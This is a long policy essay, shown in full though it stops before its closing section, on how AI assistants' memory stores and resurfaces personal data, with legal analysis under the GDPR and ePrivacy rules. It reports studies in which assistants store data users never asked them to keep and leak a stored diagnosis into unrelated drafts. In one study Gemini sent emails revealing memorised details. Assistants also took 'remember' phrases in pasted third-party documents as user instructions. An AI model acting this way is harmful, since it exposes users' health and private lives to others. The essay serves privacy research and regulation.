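Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to shorten an email to her manager. The email explains that she has Crohn's disease and needs to work from home for three weeks. She does not ask ChatGPT to remember anything. ChatGPT may still be able to find her diagnosis in three places: the chat transcript, an entry in its memory and, if she has connected her email account, the email she sent.

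In June she wants a letter asking her landlord to renew the lease. The software might give the model a prompt like this one, which is simplified:

```
Notes about the user
- Works as a bookkeeper
- Has Crohn's disease; worked from home in March 2026
- Prefers short, formal letters

Task
Write to my landlord and ask to renew the lease for a year.
```

The note about short letters is useful here. The note about her illness is irrelevant to the lease, but it is also in the model's input, so the draft could include a sentence such as "For health reasons, I would value the stability of another year." If she sends it without noticing, her landlord learns something she had told only her manager.

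This will not happen every time. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the response. The sentence about her health could still appear, since it might make the letter more persuasive. ChatGPT may list the sources it used below its answer, but the list can be incomplete.

Other assistants have different rules for health information. Claude does not store it unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics, and turning the setting on later does not add the March email. On a paid plan, she could still ask Claude to find the old chat, since search has a separate setting and Anthropic mentions no exception for health in search. Microsoft designed the consumer version of Copilot to filter out health information, except in an optional feature called Copilot Health. Google's help page describes no such filter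 for Gemini's saved information.

Suppose she notices the sentence in the draft and wants ChatGPT to forget her illness. What remains depends on what she does:

| Her action | What remains |
|---|---|
| Deletes the March chat | The separate memory entry and any email in a connected account |
| Deletes the memory entry | The March chat, and possibly a log of the entry for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Everything, though ChatGPT should mention it less |
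| Turns off the use of past chats | The chats and saved facts, while OpenAI deletes details drawn from past chats within 30 days |
| Deletes the entry, the March chat and the summary's mention of it, and disconnects her email | Possibly the log for up to 30 days, and the June chat with the draft letter |

Users can easily overlook the June chat, where ChatGPT made another copy of the memory by using it. OpenAI advises them to delete the information from every place where it appears.

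Claude also keeps a memory entry after the user deletes the chat it came from. In Anthropic's older design, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the profile. The newer design gives users more detailed control but leaves them more to delete. Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps saved facts until the user deletes them, while details it inferred from chats disappear within seven days after the user has deleted every chat that mentions them. In the consumer version of Copilot, turning off personalization erases the memories but leaves the conversations, which Microsoft keeps for 18 months by default. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* explains that deleting a chat also deletes its record in the user's activity log, but saved information has a separate delete button.

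Hulu's visitors had a similar problem when cookies they had deleted were restored, but Hulu hid the spare copy. The companies that make AI assistants describe theirs in help pages, and many users would be annoyed if deleting old chats also erased their preferences. But someone who hasn't read those pages could reasonably expect that deleting their only conversation about an illness would be enough to make the assistant forget it.

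### What assistants store

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies that used memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts. Its 80 participants, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data from OpenAI and donated them, providing 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries from messages that contained no phrase such as "remember" or "save". About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained something psychological, such as a goal, a belief or a fear of failure. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy at the time was not to save such information unless the user asked.

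The 96% probably overstates how often ChatGPT saved things against people's wishes. Someone who writes "from now on, use British spelling" wants a lasting change but uses none of the phrases the researchers searched for. The other percentages are approximate too, because a language model sorted the entries and agreed with human readers only 74% of the time on personal data. The study does suggest that most entries were accurate, since 84% were based directly on what the user had written.

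Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied a larger group in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 7,051 memory entries among 766 users and classified 41% as health disclosures. But more than three fifths of those disclosures were background details such as age or occupation, and only 260 entries were mainly about symptoms or stigmatized conditions such as mental illness. The model that classified the entries also rated 82% of them as posing no privacy risk, which is hard to reconcile with 41% containing health information.

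One of their examples is an entry recording that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. The user had probably asked about a passing illness, but the entry describes it as a lasting trait. Both studies cover the older saved facts. OpenAI's newer process is supposed to update entries over time, which could turn "has a cough" into "had a cough in March". That would be more accurate, but the illness would still be in the record.

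Jarin and colleagues tested how much assistants store from a known set of facts. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes such as an employer, a diagnosis or a debt, and chose unusual values so that a model could not easily guess them. They worked these facts into ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember anything. Then they deleted the chats, left the memory in place, and looked for each attribute on the settings page and by asking about it. Finally they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again. The results for four of the assistants were:

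| Assistant | Attributes it had stored | Attributes visible in settings | Direct questions that still revealed an attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 of 83 | 33 | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 33 of 83 | 0 | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 28 of 83 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude | 26 of 83 | 21 | 0.6% |

Jarin and colleagues put the average gap between visible and stored memory at around 20% of all 83 attributes. The gap is larger as a share of what the assistants had stored. ChatGPT's settings showed about half of what it had stored, and Gemini's and Copilot's showed nothing. OpenAI acknowledges that its summary leaves things out, but a user can't correct or delete an entry without knowing it exists.

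The results after deletion are weaker evidence. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and Microsoft allows up to seven days for some deletions in its workplace version, so a wait of 48 hours may have been too short. Copilot's rate also fell to 1.9% in a second version of the test, which suggests that timing or chance affected the results. The researchers used free accounts and only two invented people, who revealed far more about themselves in a few conversations than most users would. They ran the tests in June and July 2026, so they may have tested Claude before Anthropic introduced its topic files.

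### Memories in the wrong context

*PersistBench* tests whether models bring up memories where they don't belong. Each of its 200 tests for this combines a list of memories with a request from a different area of life. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 18 models and had another model judge whether an irrelevant memory had affected each answer. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The most common kind of test used a broad theme to link two unrelated subjects. For example, the theme of stability could link an illness with a lease.

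These rates do not show how often the problem occurs in everyday use. The researchers searched for combinations that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. A 53% rate on that measure means a single answer fails between 22% and 53% of the time, depending on how much the three answers tend to agree. When the researchers randomly swapped the memories between tests, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their earlier level. Companies have also replaced many of these models since.

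The benchmark gives better evidence of how hard the problem is to fix. A filter that passed on only the memories closely matching the request cut the failure rate from 50% to zero. But the models then failed to use helpful memories properly in 97% of the tests that called for them, up from 20%. When another model chose the memories, the results were less extreme, but 31% of tests still showed leaks and 27% missed something useful. A memory feature that never mentions the wrong thing may therefore make little use of what it has stored.

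Memory can also distort an answer without revealing anything to anyone else. In another 200 tests, the user's stored beliefs or self-image had no bearing on the correct answer, but most models still leaned towards them. The median failure rate was nearly 98%. Switching memory off reduced the problem substantially, though models also flatter users when they have no memory of them.

Another benchmark, CIMemories, covers the situation in the lease example. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it gives a model an invented user's profile, with more than 100 attributes, and a task such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Each attribute has a label showing whether it is appropriate to share for that task. Sharing medical history in a loan application, for example, counts as a violation.

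In these examples the user can still read the draft before sending it, but an agent with access to email may send it before the user sees it. Jarin and colleagues showed this with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants they tested that completed such tasks on its own. In 31.9% of attempts, its emails gave the recipient personal details that appeared only in its memory, and overall it revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once. The researchers were trying to provoke these leaks, so the test shows that they are possible but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

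Users seem to want narrower memory. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a small study, asked 20 people about using ChatGPT for software work. They liked ChatGPT remembering the details of a project, but were less comfortable when it carried personal information into unrelated chats. ChatGPT and Claude both let users give a project its own memory, which works much like a partitioned cookie.

### Cookie and memory compared

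| | Cookie | Assistant memory |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the user's browser, often with a longer record on a server | Mostly on the provider's servers, or on the user's device with some agents |
| Who can read it | The user and the servers it belongs to | The provider, the user in part, and sometimes an employer |
| Whether the user can understand it | Rarely, because it is usually a meaningless number | Usually, if the assistant shows it |
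| What it contains | An identifier or a few settings | Statements about work, health, beliefs, plans and other people |
| How it spreads | Companies place images or scripts on many sites and match their numbers | Assistants repeat it in answers and emails or pass it to connected services |
| How the user deletes it | By clearing it from the browser, though the server's record may remain | By finding every entry and source, then relying on the provider |
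| What the user gains | A working login or basket, but little directly from a tracking cookie | More relevant answers with less repetition |

Zhang and Zhu argue that memory does the same jobs as cookies: it recognizes users, personalizes a service, provides continuity and allows analysis of behaviour over time. The comparison works best for continuity. Cookies and memory both let a stateless system carry on where it left off, which can save people trouble. In OpenAI's example, a photographer asks what to buy for an underwater flash. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but names a part that fits the photographer's camera when it has memory.

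Memory is less like a cookie when it comes to recognizing the user, because the login usually does that. Websites often use a cookie to keep users logged in, and Jarin and colleagues kept their test accounts signed in by reusing saved session cookies. The cookie identifies the account, and the provider looks up the memories stored under that account. In that respect, memory is more like the record that ads.example kept under the number 7f3a91 than the number itself.

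Files on the user's own device are closer to the original cookie because they hold the information itself, and the program sends them with a request when it needs them.

Cookies and memory differ most in who can create them. Third parties can set cookies, but an assistant's memory normally belongs to a single provider, which the user chose. Other companies cannot add to it directly, though they may be able to do so indirectly. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in documents containing words such as "remember", the share of attributes stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. The documents contained the invented users' own details, but the result suggests that assistants can mistake a sentence in someone else's text for the user's instruction.

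Connected services make the boundary less clear. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a hypothetical person who asks an agent to find a physical therapist and later applies for disability support, at which point the agent uses the earlier request to recommend insurance. Each service might have permission for its own part of the task, but the person never chose to combine the information. Advertising companies needed matching numbers to combine information across services, but an agent already has it in one place.

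The information is also easier for others to use. A landlord cannot use the number 7f3a91 without the advertising company's database, but anyone can understand a sentence about Crohn's disease. The sentence may even be about someone other than the user. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) quotes a memory from CIMemories about an invented user's girlfriend, who has started weekly therapy. If she were real, an assistant she might never have used would have a record of her treatment, and only the user could see or delete it.

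Finally, people have less independent control over memory held by a provider than over cookies. Browsers can block or partition cookies, and researchers can watch them arrive, but users have no comparable program for an assistant's memory. Jarin and colleagues had to use the assistants' settings pages and answers to infer what was stored, and users who press "delete" have little other way to check that it worked.

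## Which existing rules already cover assistant memory?

The EU's cookie rule also covers other information on a user's device. In February 2026, Zhang and Zhu argued that the rule therefore covers assistant memory kept on a phone or laptop. Most assistant memory is on the provider's servers, where the GDPR matters more. Legislators didn't write either law for software that takes its own notes, and their duties are hardest to apply to notes the software has inferred or summarized.

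### Memory on the user's own device

Suppose the woman with Crohn's disease uses an agent that runs on her laptop, as OpenClaw does. In March the agent writes "Has Crohn's disease" to a file. In June she asks for the letter to her landlord, and the agent sends the note and her request to a model on another company's servers.

Zhang and Zhu set out three conditions for the cookie rule and think memory meets them easily. The operation must concern information, it must involve the user's "terminal equipment", meaning her device, and it must store or access the information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains these terms in its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), a draft that it finalized in October 2024 with few changes. The draft had a fourth condition, a public communications network, which the final version includes in the condition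 on terminal equipment, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Scope of ePrivacy Directive*. A laptop connected to the internet satisfies this combined condition.

As in *Planet49*, the information need not be personal, and the EDPB says it doesn't matter who put it on the device. The note about her illness counts as information, and so would a note that she likes short letters.

"Terminal equipment" includes phones, laptops and connected cars. The EDPB also counts storage reached over a network, but only if it works like a local disk and its sole purpose is to hold data that the user's device will process. Cloud memory does not qualify because the provider's servers process it, so the cookie rule does not cover the notes that ChatGPT or Claude stores there.

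For the EDPB, the rule covers technologies that either store information on a device or gain access to information there, however long it stays. Zhang and Zhu describe the rule as covering technologies that do both. A company stores information when its software tells the device to create it, and gains access when its software tells the device to send it. The agent told the device to create the note in March and to send it in June. The EDPB thinks the rule can apply even if one company wrote the program and another receives the note.

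The argument is weaker if the model also runs on the laptop. The EDPB accepts that an application can use information inside a device without triggering the rule, as long as neither the information nor anything derived from it leaves the device. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule in the ePrivacy* (2023), a legal commentary later updated for the final version of the guidelines, confirms that this limit survived. But it also notes that storage alone can trigger the rule, and the EDPB's wide definition of storage would cover almost anything that appears in a browser or an app. Read literally, the rule might therefore require consent for the agent to write a note that it could then use freely. Exempting fully local memory would make more sense, but the guidelines do not settle the point.

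| Where the notes are | Where the model runs | Does the cookie rule apply to the notes? | Does the GDPR apply to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | User's device | Doubtful | Hardly, if it receives no data |
| User's device | Company's servers | Yes | Yes, for what it receives |
| Company's servers | Company's servers | No | Yes |

### When local memory needs no consent

The EDPB left the exceptions to the consent requirement out of these guidelines, so we have to apply the "strictly necessary" test to memory from its wording. If the woman tells her agent to remember that she prefers short letters, she has explicitly requested a service that the agent cannot provide without storing something. As with the coyote's basket, the agent can write the note and read it later without asking for consent.

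But if the agent adds all its notes to every prompt, it also sends her diagnosis to the model company when she asks for help with a lease. The exception does not cover sending the diagnosis, even if she once asked the agent to remember it, because a letter to her landlord does not require it. The exception would be much more likely to apply if the agent sent only the relevant notes.

She may also never have asked for memory. Zhang and Zhu mention new smartphones with a built-in agent that memorizes instructions by default. Using such a phone is weak evidence that she wants it to store her instructions, and an assistant can answer most requests without memory. Both points weaken any argument by the maker that memory is part of the assistant she chose to use. The maker's case would be stronger if she had turned memory on herself.

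The advertising case is easier to decide. If the company reads the same file to choose an advertisement for a private clinic, it needs her consent, even if she asked for the note. The coyote's shop would likewise need consent to use the basket cookie to build a profile.

### Could local memory face stricter rules than cloud memory?

Zhang and Zhu have reservations about their own conclusion. If local memory falls under both the cookie rule and the GDPR, while cloud memory falls only under the GDPR, a company can avoid the cookie rule's duties by moving its users' notes to its own servers, even though that design is more intrusive. The extra duties are considerable. Zhang and Zhu cite a 2020 study by Santos and colleagues that counted 22 legal requirements for consent banners under the two laws together.

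The incentive is real but probably smaller than they suggest. A website has to ask each new visitor for consent, whereas an agent could ask its owner once, during installation. For health information, the company usually needs explicit consent under the GDPR wherever it keeps the note. The most private design, which keeps both the notes and the model on the device, is also the most likely to escape the cookie rule. The rule mainly burdens agents that keep notes on the device but send them out with each request, which protects the user less than "local" implies.

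The EDPB reads the cookie rule broadly. It considers that an email address typed into a web form is briefly stored on the device before an advertising company collects it, which is enough for the rule to apply. By the same reasoning, the rule would cover a message typed into a cloud assistant. Collecting that message for advertising, unlike sending it to get an answer, is not strictly necessary.

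Zhang and Zhu propose a new recital to confirm that the exceptions in Article 88a can apply to assistant memory. The Council has since dropped that article, but its text keeps an exception in the ePrivacy Directive for services that users request, so legislators could still add a similar explanation to that directive.

### Why may the company keep the note?

When memory is stored in the cloud, the company that runs a consumer assistant normally decides why and how to use the data, which makes it the "controller" responsible under the GDPR. In a workplace, the employer is usually the controller and the provider acts on its behalf.

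A controller needs one of six legal bases. Three are plausible for memory: a contract with the user, the user's consent, and the company's legitimate interests. A contract works well for a feature the user has signed up for, but it covers only the data that the feature needs. To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the user's interests do not outweigh it.

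These tests assume that the company knows what it will do. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by CIANum, a French advisory council on AI, and CNIL, the country's data protection authority, warns that an agent's autonomy can weaken the link between its new operations and the legal basis the company originally chose. A company might justify storing "works as a bookkeeper" as part of a memory service. If a background process later analyzes a year of chats and infers that the user fears failure, the company needs a legal basis for that inference too, even though no employee decided to make it.

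Purpose limitation raises a similar problem, because almost any reuse fits a purpose as broad as "to personalize your experience". Even copying a diagnosis from a user's email to their employer into a letter to their landlord would fit. The ICO lists purposes "set too broadly" among the new risks of AI agents. A narrower purpose, such as helping with correspondence at work, would rule out this leak but also much of what people like about memory.

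*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends dividing memory by purpose, case and user. In one of its examples, a password that a user supplied for one task should not be available when another task calls for a password. Separate facts are fairly easy to divide. A summary is harder, because "worked from home in March because of Crohn's disease" concerns both the user's job and the user's health. Once the software has merged the two, it needs a record of where each part came from to separate them again.

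Under the GDPR, training a model on the same conversations is a further purpose, so a company cannot justify it by a user's wish for a better memory. The company has to tell her about the training and have a valid legal basis for it. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

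### Sensitive data that nobody typed

The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the obvious exception is explicit consent. A contract or a legitimate interest is not enough.

A company can ask for that consent before it saves a diagnosis the user has stated. Inferences are harder to catch. Someone might ask for recipes without pork in one chat and for a work schedule that allows for Ramadan in another. The software could infer that the user is Muslim, though the user never said so and may only be cooking for a friend. A filter that checks each message for sensitive statements could miss this, so the company would also have to check what its software infers. The ICO lists unintended inference of such data as a risk of AI agents. It is awkward to ask for consent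 to an inference because the company doesn't know what the software will infer until it has inferred it.

A user's consent also cannot cover other people's data. If a user mentions his girlfriend's therapy, he cannot consent for her, and the company may have no way to reach her. The AEPD warns that an agent's memory can hold data about people who were never meant to be part of the task, and it recommends filtering that data out. This seems the only practical answer for health information about people who don't use the assistant.

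### What data protection by default requires

Under the GDPR, a company's default settings must limit processing to the data necessary for each purpose. This limit covers how much data the company collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. Assistant memory fits this duty poorly because the software often saves details in case they become useful. In March, for example, nobody could say whether the woman's diagnosis would be needed in June.

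The French and Spanish authorities suggest ways to limit how much an assistant stores without having to predict what will matter later. CIANum and CNIL propose memories of limited size, in which entries expire or are replaced by newer ones. The AEPD recommends fixed retention periods and, for some uses, persistent memory that is off by default or that the user can switch off. It adds that switching memory off is different from telling the assistant to ignore what it has stored. By that standard, choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT is not equivalent to deleting the memory.

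Expiry dates work better for facts than for profiles. A program can delete "has a cough" after a month. But if it has already used the cough to infer "often worries about her health", that inference has no natural expiry date, and each revision of the profile can make it look new.

### Seeing, deleting and moving a memory

The right of access covers all the personal data a company holds about someone, including conclusions its software has drawn. Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's settings page shows only part of its memory, and a page like that cannot fully answer an access request. The AEPD also expects the system's logs to be available when people exercise their rights.

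*A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for a privacy professionals' association, explains that assistants can store past conversations as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software find passages with a related meaning. A user who asked for their data and received only these numbers would learn nothing, so the company should also supply the text they represent. The column adds that when the software reuses a memory, logs may record it again, including in steps the user never sees.

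Those extra copies make erasure difficult. CIANum and CNIL give the example of someone who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and cannot tell whether the agent's various memories still contain it. A user can also ask the company to erase everything about her illness, which goes further than deleting one chat. To comply, the company has to find every note that drew on that chat. If its software didn't record which chats each note drew on, the safest method would be to delete the profile and write a new one from the remaining conversations.

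Correcting a mistake involves the same search. When several agents have separate memories, one may keep using an old entry after another's memory has been corrected. CIANum and CNIL suggest that the software compare the memories to find contradictions.

The right to data portability lets people take their data to another company in a machine-readable form, but it is narrower than the right of access. It covers only data the person has provided, and only if the company relies on consent or a contract to process it. The woman could take her messages and the facts she told the assistant to save. She probably could not demand the profile inferred from them, since European data protection authorities have read "provided" as excluding inferences. This limit matters less if she hasn't deleted her old chats, because a rival assistant could build a new profile from them.

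### What regulators have said and done

The European authorities' most detailed work on memory so far is advice. The AEPD's guidance of February 2026 is addressed to organizations that use agents and excludes domestic use, although its recommendations would also suit a personal ChatGPT account. The French note of July 2026 is exploratory (Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco, 2026, *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council*). It states that the GDPR applies in full to agents but acknowledges that the regulation was written for processing that people plan and carry out.

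CIANum and CNIL want the EDPB to write recommendations specifically for agents. The EDPB has been working on related subjects. In July 2026 it published draft guidelines on collecting web data to train generative AI, and in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) it promised joint guidelines with the Commission on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. In July, CIANum and CNIL expected the joint guidelines by the end of the year.

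The ICO's January 2026 report on agents presents early thinking and is explicitly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The ICO is concerned that personal assistants will concentrate a lot of information in one place. It also warns that an attacker could insert false information into an agent's memory, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. The ICO plans workshops with industry and new guidance on automated decisions. In the meantime, it holds organizations responsible for what their agents do with personal data.

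Regulators have imposed penalties over chatbots and training data more broadly. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data. The case concerned the whole service rather than its memory, but any provider of memory also needs a legal basis.

In the United States, the FTC still relies largely on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. King and colleagues report that it has acted against three companies that used personal information to train AI systems, and made them delete the data and the algorithms. That remedy would suit memory well, since deleting a user's chats achieves little if the company keeps the profile it made from them. When King and colleagues wrote in 2025, the FTC had taken no privacy action against a large developer of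 language models. That September, it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain, among other things, how they use personal information from conversations. The orders do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

California's privacy act gives people more rights. Residents can find out what personal information a company holds, correct it, have it deleted, stop its sale or sharing, and limit the use of sensitive information, though the act does not prohibit companies from collecting personal information. The act counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or behaviour, and many assistant memories closely fit that description. However, the right to deletion covers information collected "from the consumer", so a company could argue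 that it must delete what a user wrote but may keep the inferences it drew.

American legislators have paid more attention to chatbots' safety, especially for children, than to users' privacy. Zweifel-Keegan counts dozens of state bills on chatbots but finds few with specific privacy rules. The Consumer Federation of America's model bill would address the use of chatbot inferences for advertising, users' access to their own chat logs, and the unrequested classification of users' personalities. Zweifel-Keegan doubts that rules limited to "inputs" and "outputs" would be enough, because an assistant also produces and stores material between the two.

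## What does the cookie history teach about default settings for memory?

European law requires cautious defaults, but companies can still decide much of what an assistant does for people who never open the settings page. A few companies make that decision for most users. King and colleagues cite an estimate that six American developers account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market, and ChatGPT alone for more than half.

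### Why people keep the setting they are given

People can keep a default setting for at least three reasons. Changing it takes effort, they may take it as a recommendation from someone who knows the product better than they do, and many never learn that they have a choice.

The history of cookies has clear examples of people accepting defaults to avoid effort or out of ignorance. Annoyance drove many of the clicks on the German shop's banner, and few people with a DoubleClick cookie ever visited the website where they could refuse it. Evidence that people treated a default as advice is harder to find, because the banner experiments did not separate the three causes. Someone who leaves a ticked box alone may trust the site, not want to bother, or not have noticed the box.

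The right remedy depends on why people keep the default. A simpler switch helps people who find the current one tedious, and a notice helps people who don't know about it. Neither does much for someone who assumes the company chose the best setting for them.

All three causes could apply to memory. ChatGPT's memory controls are three levels down, under Settings, Personalization and Memory. Claude shows a crossed-out icon next to a chat if the user has turned memory off for it, but Anthropic notes that chats with memory on have no icon. Netscape's first browsers also gave no sign that they had accepted a cookie.

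### What starts on in late 2026

Anthropic states its defaults in detail, while OpenAI's are harder to determine. ChatGPT's help page says that memory controls vary by plan and region, but not whether memory is on by default. In June 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on free users' recent conversations, Neowin reported that free users outside Europe would have memory on by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said only that free users who already had memory enabled would get the upgrade automatically. In the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, OpenAI asked free users first.

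Gemini's default settings differ by source of information. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini cannot use Gmail, Photos and other apps until the user connects them. But Gemini's use of past chats is on by default, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

| Assistant | Starts on | Starts off, or asks first | Chat without memory |
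|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Apparently memory, including past chats, for free users outside Europe | Past chats for free users in Europe (June 2025); the newest form of memory in regulated workplaces | Temporary chat |
| Claude | Memory on personal plans and in most business organizations created since 31 October 2026; search of past chats on paid plans | Sensitive topics; memory in older business organizations | Incognito chat, or memory off for one chat |
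| Gemini | Past chats | Gmail, Photos and other connected apps | Temporary chat, or personalization off for one chat |

Age and location can also affect which memory features and controls users get. Parents can manage some memory controls on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account. When Google launched Gemini's memory of past chats in 2025, it did not offer the feature to under-18s or in the UK, according to Make Tech Easier's *Google Gemini Will Soon Remember Your Old Chats*.

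A chat without memory still leaves a record for a while. According to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, OpenAI can store temporary chats for as long as 30 days to check for safety problems. On Claude's business plans, an employer can export an employee's incognito chats.

### How the defaults have moved

Most changes since launch have expanded what an assistant does for a user who leaves the settings alone. Someone who left ChatGPT's memory on in 2024 had a list of saved facts. By 2026, leaving it on could also cover past chats and a profile that ChatGPT keeps revising. OpenAI notifies people when they get the newest version, and some can go back to the list. But in *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users complain that they no longer get a separate switch for past chats when they choose the list. One wants ChatGPT to keep only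 what they tell it to keep.

Claude's memory defaults have changed more. When Claude could first search past chats, an Anthropic spokesperson said it would do so only when told to and would not build a profile of the user, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. By March 2026, Syracuse University was telling staff and students that Claude kept a running summary of what it learned about them, and that search and memory were both on by default.

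Anthropic changed its memory defaults between August and November 2026, according to two versions of its help page. In August, memory was off by default for business customers, and each project had a separate memory. By November, memory was on by default in most new business organizations. Projects now also draw on the user's general memory, and Claude can use what it learns in a project elsewhere, unless the user turns this off. In August, turning memory off for an organization deleted everyone's entries. Anthropic now keeps them, but employees cannot see or delete them until the employer turns memory back on.

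Some changes gave users more control. Anthropic added the switch for a single chat, and OpenAI now lets people keep an existing project's memory separate from everything else. When OpenAI allowed temporary chats to use memory in August 2026, it left that option off by default. Careful users therefore have better tools than they did in 2024, but they need to know these tools exist.

### What do users know, and what do they change?

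There is little public evidence on how many people have opened their memory settings or turned memory off. The companies' help pages give no figures. The studies of donated ChatGPT accounts measured what the assistant had stored, which reveals little about whether people had looked at it.

In July 2026, OpenAI began letting American adults connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. In September it reported that more than 70% of those who had done so had chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. OpenAI does not say how many people that was or how it presented the choice. The figure probably overstates how willing other users would be, because it covers only people who had already decided to connect their health data.

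Even so, it is evidence that people do sometimes change settings. The announcement implies that ChatGPT had previously asked each time unless the user chose otherwise. If so, most of these users changed a default that kept interrupting them. A default that stores information silently doesn't remind them in this way.

### Does the default matter more than the options?

Netscape's setting for blocking third-party cookies is good evidence that defaults matter. Hardly anyone used it, whereas Safari's default also covered people who never opened the settings. The German experiment with ticked and empty boxes supports the same conclusion.

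Other episodes count against the lesson. Many people in the 2000s regularly deleted cookies that their browsers kept by default. A default also achieves little if other companies can ignore or get around it, as they did with P3P and Microsoft's Do Not Track signal.

With assistant memory, the same company controls the setting and stores the data, so no advertiser has to cooperate for "off" to work. But the company can also change what "on" covers. The advertising networks' code of 2000 required a company to get the user's agreement before applying a changed privacy policy to information it already had. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats, it did something similar for free users in Europe, but not for those elsewhere who already had memory on.

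The bigger difference is that many people want an assistant to remember them. Blocking a third-party cookie usually caused people little inconvenience, but if they turn memory off, they have to repeat things to the assistant. Any single default will be wrong for many people.

But a wrong default is easier to notice when memory is off than when it is on. If memory is off and the woman with Crohn's disease would have liked it on, she finds out as soon as she has to ask for a short letter again, and the assistant could then offer to remember her preference. If memory is on and she would have wanted it off, she may not find out until her illness appears in the letter to her landlord, and she could miss it even then if she doesn't read the draft closely. This is a good reason to start with memory off for health information, but a weak reason to do so for the length of her letters.

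### Do companies choose the default that earns them most?

The browser makers' choices mostly fit this explanation. Apple, which had no advertising network to protect, blocked third-party cookies, while Netscape, Microsoft and Google had business reasons to accept them.

But revenue could explain Google's decision whether it kept the cookies or removed them, so it would not have helped anyone predict which it would do. If Google had removed them, its rivals would have said that it did so to strengthen its own advertising business, as they feared at the time. Revenue also doesn't easily explain Microsoft's Do Not Track default, which brought the company no obvious income.

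AI companies have several financial reasons to turn memory on. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) points out that people have more to lose by switching assistants when their current one knows them well. OpenAI may also use remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. And ChatGPT's cheapest plans carry advertising, which OpenAI began introducing in the UK in June 2026. OpenAI did not say in its announcement of that launch whether memories help to select the advertisements.

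Revenue does not explain every choice, however. Because of cost, OpenAI could offer free users its newer form of memory only after it cut the required computing power to about a fifth. The extra question for Europeans in 2025 probably reflected the law. Anthropic leaves memory of sensitive topics off, although storing them would make Claude more useful to some customers.

Companies that rely on subscriptions also have a reason to avoid memories that customers dislike, since an embarrassing letter could lose them a subscriber. Advertising networks had no such relationship with the people they tracked. This difference protects users only against mistakes they notice, because a customer is unlikely to cancel over a profile she has never seen.

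### Do repeated questions wear people out?

Cookie banners suggest that people agree to tracking when they tire of being asked, but iPhones are a counterexample. When Apple made apps ask before tracking people, most refused. They could keep refusing because saying no took one tap and settled the matter for that app. On many cookie banners, accepting is the quickest way to dismiss the question. Tired people tend to give whichever answer stops the questions, so the design of the question determines whether they accept or refuse.

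Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that asks after every request what it may store, for how long and for what purpose. They expect people either to stop using it or to give in and share everything, as many do with cookies. The 70% of ChatGPT's health users who chose not to be asked each time may have given in too, or they may have found the feature useful. OpenAI took the figure as a reason to change the default. Since September 2026, ChatGPT can use newly connected health data without asking each time, unless people have changed their general settings. It still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data, but new users who want to be asked each time now have to find a setting.

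Services can also repeat a request only to users who refuse it. A journalist at Android Central kept Gemini's connection to other apps off and was repeatedly asked to turn it on. This is one person's experience, but it resembles cookie banners that reappear only for visitors who refuse. The EU's governments want websites to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. An assistant with memory could also store a user's refusal.

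People can decide about memory more easily than about cookies, because an assistant can ask a question anyone can answer, such as "Should I remember that you have Crohn's disease?" A cookie banner may ask for consent on behalf of hundreds of advertising partners, and few people can judge that request.

### Five ways to handle one diagnosis

Companies can choose from more than "on" and "off". The email about working from home in March and the letter to the landlord in June show how five designs would differ:

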